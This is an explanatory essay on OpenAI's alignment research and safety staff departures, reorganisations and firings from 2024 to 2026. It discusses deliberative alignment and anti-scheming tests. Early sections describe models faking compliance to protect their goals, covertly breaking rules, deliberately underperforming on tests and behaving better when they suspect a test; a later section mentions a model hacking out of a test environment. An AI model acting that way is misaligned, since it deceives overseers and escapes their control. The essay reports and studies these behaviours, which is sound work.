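By 2026 OpenAI's models were acting on their own for long stretches, in situations no written rule covered. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, says that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". It organises its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The new version drops much of the detailed advice on style but keeps firm limits and human oversight, and it still treats instructions as usually the best evidence of what people want. OpenAI is also exploring ways to train models on why the principles matter.

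The change is smaller than the new headings suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions line by line and found them "philosophically and practically similar". His main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. This is a serious weakness because the new version relies more on judgment, which matters most when the answer isn't obvious.

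### Better products, but what about stronger systems?

Mowshowitz had made a broader criticism in *On Deliberative Alignment* in early 2025. He praised the method as good work on "mundane safety", by which he meant getting a model to follow OpenAI's content policy. He wrote that using it as the main strategy for aligning more capable models would "scare the hell out of me".

He argues that deliberative alignment helps a model that already shares its developers' aims but makes mistakes in applying them, because time to think and a copy of the rules will reduce those mistakes. A model with different aims could use both to work out how to appear obedient. During training, it might realise that OpenAI was about to change the model's goals, and pretend to comply in order to protect them. Another model does the scoring, and people check the results only afterwards, so they would catch only the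 faults they could recognise.

The objection also applies to rule-based rewards and the instruction hierarchy. A grader can enforce a rule only if someone thought to write it and the grader can tell when an answer breaks it. Neither method helps when an answer is too complicated for people or AI graders to judge, which is the problem the Superalignment team was set up to solve.

In December 2024, before Mowshowitz wrote, OpenAI had reported that the benefits of deliberative alignment carried over to safety problems the training didn't cover. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* later partly addressed his criticism by testing this on covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test, which are closer to what he feared. Across 26 evaluations unlike those used in training, deliberative alignment cut the rate of covert actions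 by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. It also largely stopped models from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had trained into them, though further red teaming still found misbehaviour.

So the method can do more than stop a chatbot from giving criminal advice. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that someone seemed to be testing their alignment, and the researchers showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may therefore have happened because the models suspected a test. A system too capable for people to supervise would probably be even better at recognising one.

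## Who left, who stayed and what continued

By the end of 2024, most of the people who had led OpenAI's alignment research had left the company. Some of the work stopped when they left, and some continued without them.

### The 2024 departures in order

The exits began in April. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, resigned. The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on the weak-to-strong paper, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety, which he had shown to three outside researchers after checking it for sensitive material.

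Sutskever and Leike resigned in the same week in May. Sutskever called OpenAI's progress miraculous and later founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership and had reached a breaking point, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. He joined Anthropic. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, moved its remaining members to other research teams and put John Schulman in charge of alignment research. It also set up a committee to advise the board on safety and security.

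Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist whom Leike and Sutskever had recruited to their team for two years, gave a warmer account in *Openness on OpenAI*. Leike's resignation shocked him, but in those two years at the office he had never found "a smoke-filled room" where people laughed at those who took safety seriously. He described the staff he met as smart, earnest and serious about the mission. He admitted that he had mostly met people who cared about safety, and thought outsiders could fairly ask whether good intentions would survive bad incentives.

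One reader replied that nobody would have let Aaronson into such a room. Another suggested that technology companies often keep a "science project" going to placate valued technical staff, and that Superalignment might have been one. Aaronson answered that he had talked to many of the people who left, and that their view of the leaders' motives was closer to his than to his critics'. This makes deliberate deception less likely, but it doesn't explain why managers refused the team computing power.

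Schulman left for Anthropic in August, less than three months after taking over. He said publicly that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He added that a lack of support was not the reason, and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in alignment. His statement is the best evidence that not every 2024 departure was a protest.

Later that month Kokotajlo told Fortune that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and about 16 were left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Those who left included Collin Burns, Jeff Wu, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Steven Bills, Jonathan Uesato and Yuri Burda. Kokotajlo did not think they had coordinated. He described "people sort of individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. He also said that its communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish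 about the risks of AGI.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and welcomed rigorous debate about risk, but did not address the count. Kokotajlo is a critic and could not speak for everyone who left, but the named departures support his claim of a large loss. He did not count the many people working on the safety of current products. He also said that some former Superalignment members had found other teams where they could do similar work.

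Miles Brundage was the last of these senior staff to leave. He led the AGI Readiness team, which Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, describes as thinking about policies to help both the company and society. When he announced his exit on 23 October, he wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading laboratory, nor the world was ready for AGI. He wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. OpenAI dissolved his team and moved its members to other groups. Brundage did not single out OpenAI for criticism, so his exit is weaker evidence than Leike's that the company treated safety research badly.

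### What the leavers were free to say

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreements could also forbid any mention of their existence, so Hilton could not disclose his until that month. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

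Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from the agreements.

Before then, outsiders could infer very little from a former employee's silence. Suppose 20 people leave a company and ten of them have serious criticisms. If eight of those ten sign non-disparagement agreements, the public hears from only two critics and might guess that a tenth of the leavers were unhappy, when half were. Praise is also hard to interpret, since the agreements permitted it while forbidding criticism.

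The non-disparagement agreements affect the evidence about earlier departures more than the evidence about later ones. It is unclear which of the people who left in 2020–2021 had signed one, so the lack of public complaint at the time is poor evidence that they left on good terms. Schulman's praise for the leadership is more credible because it came after OpenAI had released people from the agreements. Aaronson's account is also more credible, because he told a reader that, as far as he knew, he hadn't signed one, and as a temporary contractor he had no equity to lose.

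People were still not free to discuss confidential matters after the non-disparagement agreements ended. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind signed an open letter arguing that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticizes the group for offering few details. The confidentiality agreements may explain why, but outsiders still had little they could check. There is also an opposing bias toward criticism, because people with a grievance have more reason to speak up than people who left contentedly.

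### The authors of six papers

Author lists avoid some of these problems because they record who did the work, regardless of what anyone said about it later. The table covers six of the main studies. "Unknown" means it is not known where a person went after leaving.

| Study | Lead authors | Senior leaders | Authors known to have left by December 2024, and where they went |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Ouyang, Wu | Leike, Lowe | Askell, Leike, Schulman (Anthropic); Christiano, Hilton (Alignment Research Center); Wu (unknown) |
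| "Let's Verify Step by Step" | Lightman, Kosaraju | Cobbe | Leike, Schulman (Anthropic); Sutskever (Safe Superintelligence); Burda, Edwards (unknown) |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Burns, Izmailov | Leike, Sutskever | Kirchner, Leike (Anthropic); Sutskever (Safe Superintelligence); Aschenbrenner (his own investment firm); Burns, Izmailov, Wu (unknown) |
| Sparse autoencoders | Gao, Dupré la Tour | Leike, Sutskever, then Farhi | Leike (Anthropic); Sutskever (Safe Superintelligence); Radford (independent research); Wu (unknown) |
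| CriticGPT | McAleese, Pokorny | Leike | Leike (Anthropic) |
| Prover-verifier games | Kirchner, Chen | Leike | Kirchner, Leike (Anthropic); Burda, Edwards (unknown) |

Leike is an author of all six papers. At least seven of the weak-to-strong paper's 12 authors left OpenAI, as did four of the prover-verifier paper's six, but only one of CriticGPT's six left. The InstructGPT entry is a minimum because the later careers of several of its 20 authors are hard to trace. It is also unclear whether Ouyang and Lowe were still at OpenAI at the end of 2024.

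The people who stayed tended to work on things OpenAI could use. Lightman, Kosaraju and Cobbe went on to work on o1, and Maja Trębacz, who co-wrote the CriticGPT paper, went on to work on the Codex code reviewer. The weak-to-strong paper had no clear use in a product, and neither of its lead authors stayed at OpenAI. The sparse autoencoder paper doesn't fit neatly, since both its lead authors stayed although no product is known to use the method. Six papers are too few to prove a pattern. If there is one, researchers may leave when a company has no use for their work, or the company may drop the work because nobody is left to do it.

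### Three handovers compared

OpenAI's alignment research went through three big changes of leadership and fared best after the one in 2021. Under Leike, Christiano's old team finished the work he had planned and then took up new problems. It helped that most of the team stayed and that its work had obvious commercial value. This shows that OpenAI could replace one strong leader with another, but not how the team would have managed without one.

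Interpretability research fared much worse after Chris Olah left. OpenAI published no major study on the subject for more than two years, and the work recovered partly with advice and designs from Olah and his new colleagues at Anthropic.

The Superalignment handover was harder to manage than the other two because both leaders left at the same time, their replacement left within three months, and the company broke up the team. OpenAI still kept publishing safety research. The next table lists the major studies and methods by subject, but it is not complete. A dash means no major study in that period.

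| Subject | July 2023 to May 2024 | June to December 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisors for strong models | Weak-to-strong generalization | – | – |
| Helping people check a model's work | – | CriticGPT, prover-verifier games | Codex code reviewer |
| Looking inside models | – | Sparse autoencoders | "Toxic persona" study, tracing of misaligned answers |
| Training on written rules | Instruction hierarchy, first Model Spec | Rule-based rewards, deliberative alignment | Anti-scheming tests, revised Model Specs |
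| Monitoring reasoning and long tasks | – | Decision to leave o1's reasoning mostly alone | Tests of how well reasoning can be monitored, monitoring of long-running models |

Superalignment published one major paper in its ten months, and three more came out in the two months after it closed. Its members had done most of the work on those three before the leaders left, so the increase doesn't show that dissolving the team was harmless or helpful. The many projects that began afterwards are a fairer test.

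OpenAI's research shifted toward faults it could observe in its current models and away from how to supervise systems that did not exist yet. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is a good example. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed. They paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

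This safety work was useful and did not need Leike or Sutskever, but it deals with failures that people can recognise. The Superalignment team had been asking what to do about failures that people cannot recognise. Leike and Kirchner returned to that question at Anthropic in 2026, while OpenAI published no major follow-up to its weak-to-strong paper.

### What the leaders contributed

When its safety leaders left, OpenAI may have lost the people who supplied the research ideas, or who protected safety staff and computing power from other demands. Or the leaders may mainly have attracted people who would otherwise have done similar research elsewhere, in which case their leaving moved the work without reducing it much.

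The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI's safety research depended on Leike's and Sutskever's ideas. Its later research on personas and on monitoring a model's reasoning owed little to a plan by either of them, and other researchers developed the 2024 methods for training on written rules. But the weak-to-strong research seems to have stopped at OpenAI after its leaders left. OpenAI's other researchers could evidently think of good projects, but they may not have been able to think of more projects of that kind.

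There is better evidence that the leaders protected the team. Most of Kahn's sources said the team's computing budget suffered once Sutskever could no longer defend it. Kokotajlo told Goldman that people focused on AGI safety were being "increasingly marginalized" and that the board crisis of November 2023 had "sealed the deal". But he had been considering leaving before the crisis, so it probably worsened an existing problem. Both accounts come from people unhappy with the company.

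The departing leaders also attracted colleagues. Schulman and Kirchner went to the same company as Leike, much as an earlier group had followed Dario Amodei out of OpenAI. OpenAI gained researchers from elsewhere too. Mia Glaese and Nat McAleese had worked on DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot before they joined OpenAI, where McAleese led the CriticGPT study.

But not everyone would necessarily have done the same work elsewhere. Leike and Sutskever seem to have brought Aaronson into AI safety. He wrote that he had mostly avoided the subject of AI's dangers for 15 years, which he now considered a huge mistake. After his time at OpenAI, he planned to turn part of his academic research towards AI safety and recruit students to work on it.

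Protection probably explains the most about what happened inside OpenAI. A company can hire new people with good ideas, but a project with no product needs someone senior to keep defending its budget. Attraction explains more about the field as a whole, because many of the people who left kept working on alignment. They gave up direct influence over OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could still choose to use their later published results, as it had with Anthropic's autoencoder design.

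### New teams and new heads, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI replaced the lost teams with new ones, several of which were also short-lived. On 25 September 2024, Altman announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Mira Murati announced her resignation the same day. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven employees elsewhere in early 2026 and made Achiam "chief futurist". Gizmodo noted that he resigned in July 2026, a few days before news broke that the head of safety systems was also leaving.

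Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems in 2024, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Until his exit, he was a good example of someone who stayed and had influence, as he co-authored all three of the 2024 papers on training safety rules into products.

When he left, OpenAI made Glaese vice president of research and safety, a new post overseeing its safety teams, and made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems. Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI put safety under a research leader.

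Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the change would give safety "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches (Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). An OpenAI spokesperson also argued that making the right safety decisions requires understanding what a model can do, and that making the right research decisions requires understanding how they affect safety.

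This argument has some merit. Superalignment had its own leaders and a public promise of computing power, but still could not get the resources it wanted. Safety staff who work alongside the people building a model can find problems while they are still easy to fix. The risk is that the same executive is now responsible for both progress and caution, and may settle a conflict between the two before anyone more senior hears of it. OpenAI's decision that September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which Jain explained in public, is evidence that the new arrangement could still stop a launch.

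More people left over the summer. Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked on the GPT-4 system cards and later chaired the Safety Advisory Group, left in July. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists these exits with those of several business executives before an expected public offering. One source told Axios that the wider departures were an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. That may be true of the business executives, but nobody has offered public evidence that it applies to the safety staff.

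In August the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that the Financial Times had described much the same arrangement, with senior staff in existing teams taking charge of each subject.

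The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what to call the change. The practical question is whether anyone below Jain still looks at all the risks together, since some cross the boundaries between areas, as when a model uses its hacking skills to get out of a test environment. OpenAI had hired a head of preparedness earlier in the year but, in its denial as Constantin quotes it, did not say what that person's job now was.

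### Three dismissals in October 2026

That autumn, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in its most disputed personnel decision since 2024. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought. They had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in that July. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent research group that OpenAI had asked to examine what happened.

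OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not disclose the specific reasons. OpenAI wrote in a public statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

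The three published a joint letter on 8 October and gave separate accounts of their cases. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, but not in writing, that he lost his job because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. According to their letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, much as Aschenbrenner had said of his own document two years earlier.

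They also denied leaking concerns to The Information, which had published an article in September about how well OpenAI could monitor its latest Astra model. They urged OpenAI to keep its models open to monitoring and to honour its commitment to let outside auditors work inside the company.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these statements who is right. A company has to protect confidential information, and the accounts of people it has just fired are not neutral. But OpenAI's explanation is too vague to check, while Korbak's and Wang's accounts are specific enough for the company to rebut if false. Whatever their reason, the dismissals may also discourage other staff, since those who work with auditors have to decide what they can safely share. Wang warned her former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". David Robinson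 resigned from the safety team that same autumn.

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict what outside auditors can see. OpenAI's claim that the firings had nothing to do with safety will be more credible if METR keeps the access it had for the Hugging Face investigation, and harder to defend if it doesn't.
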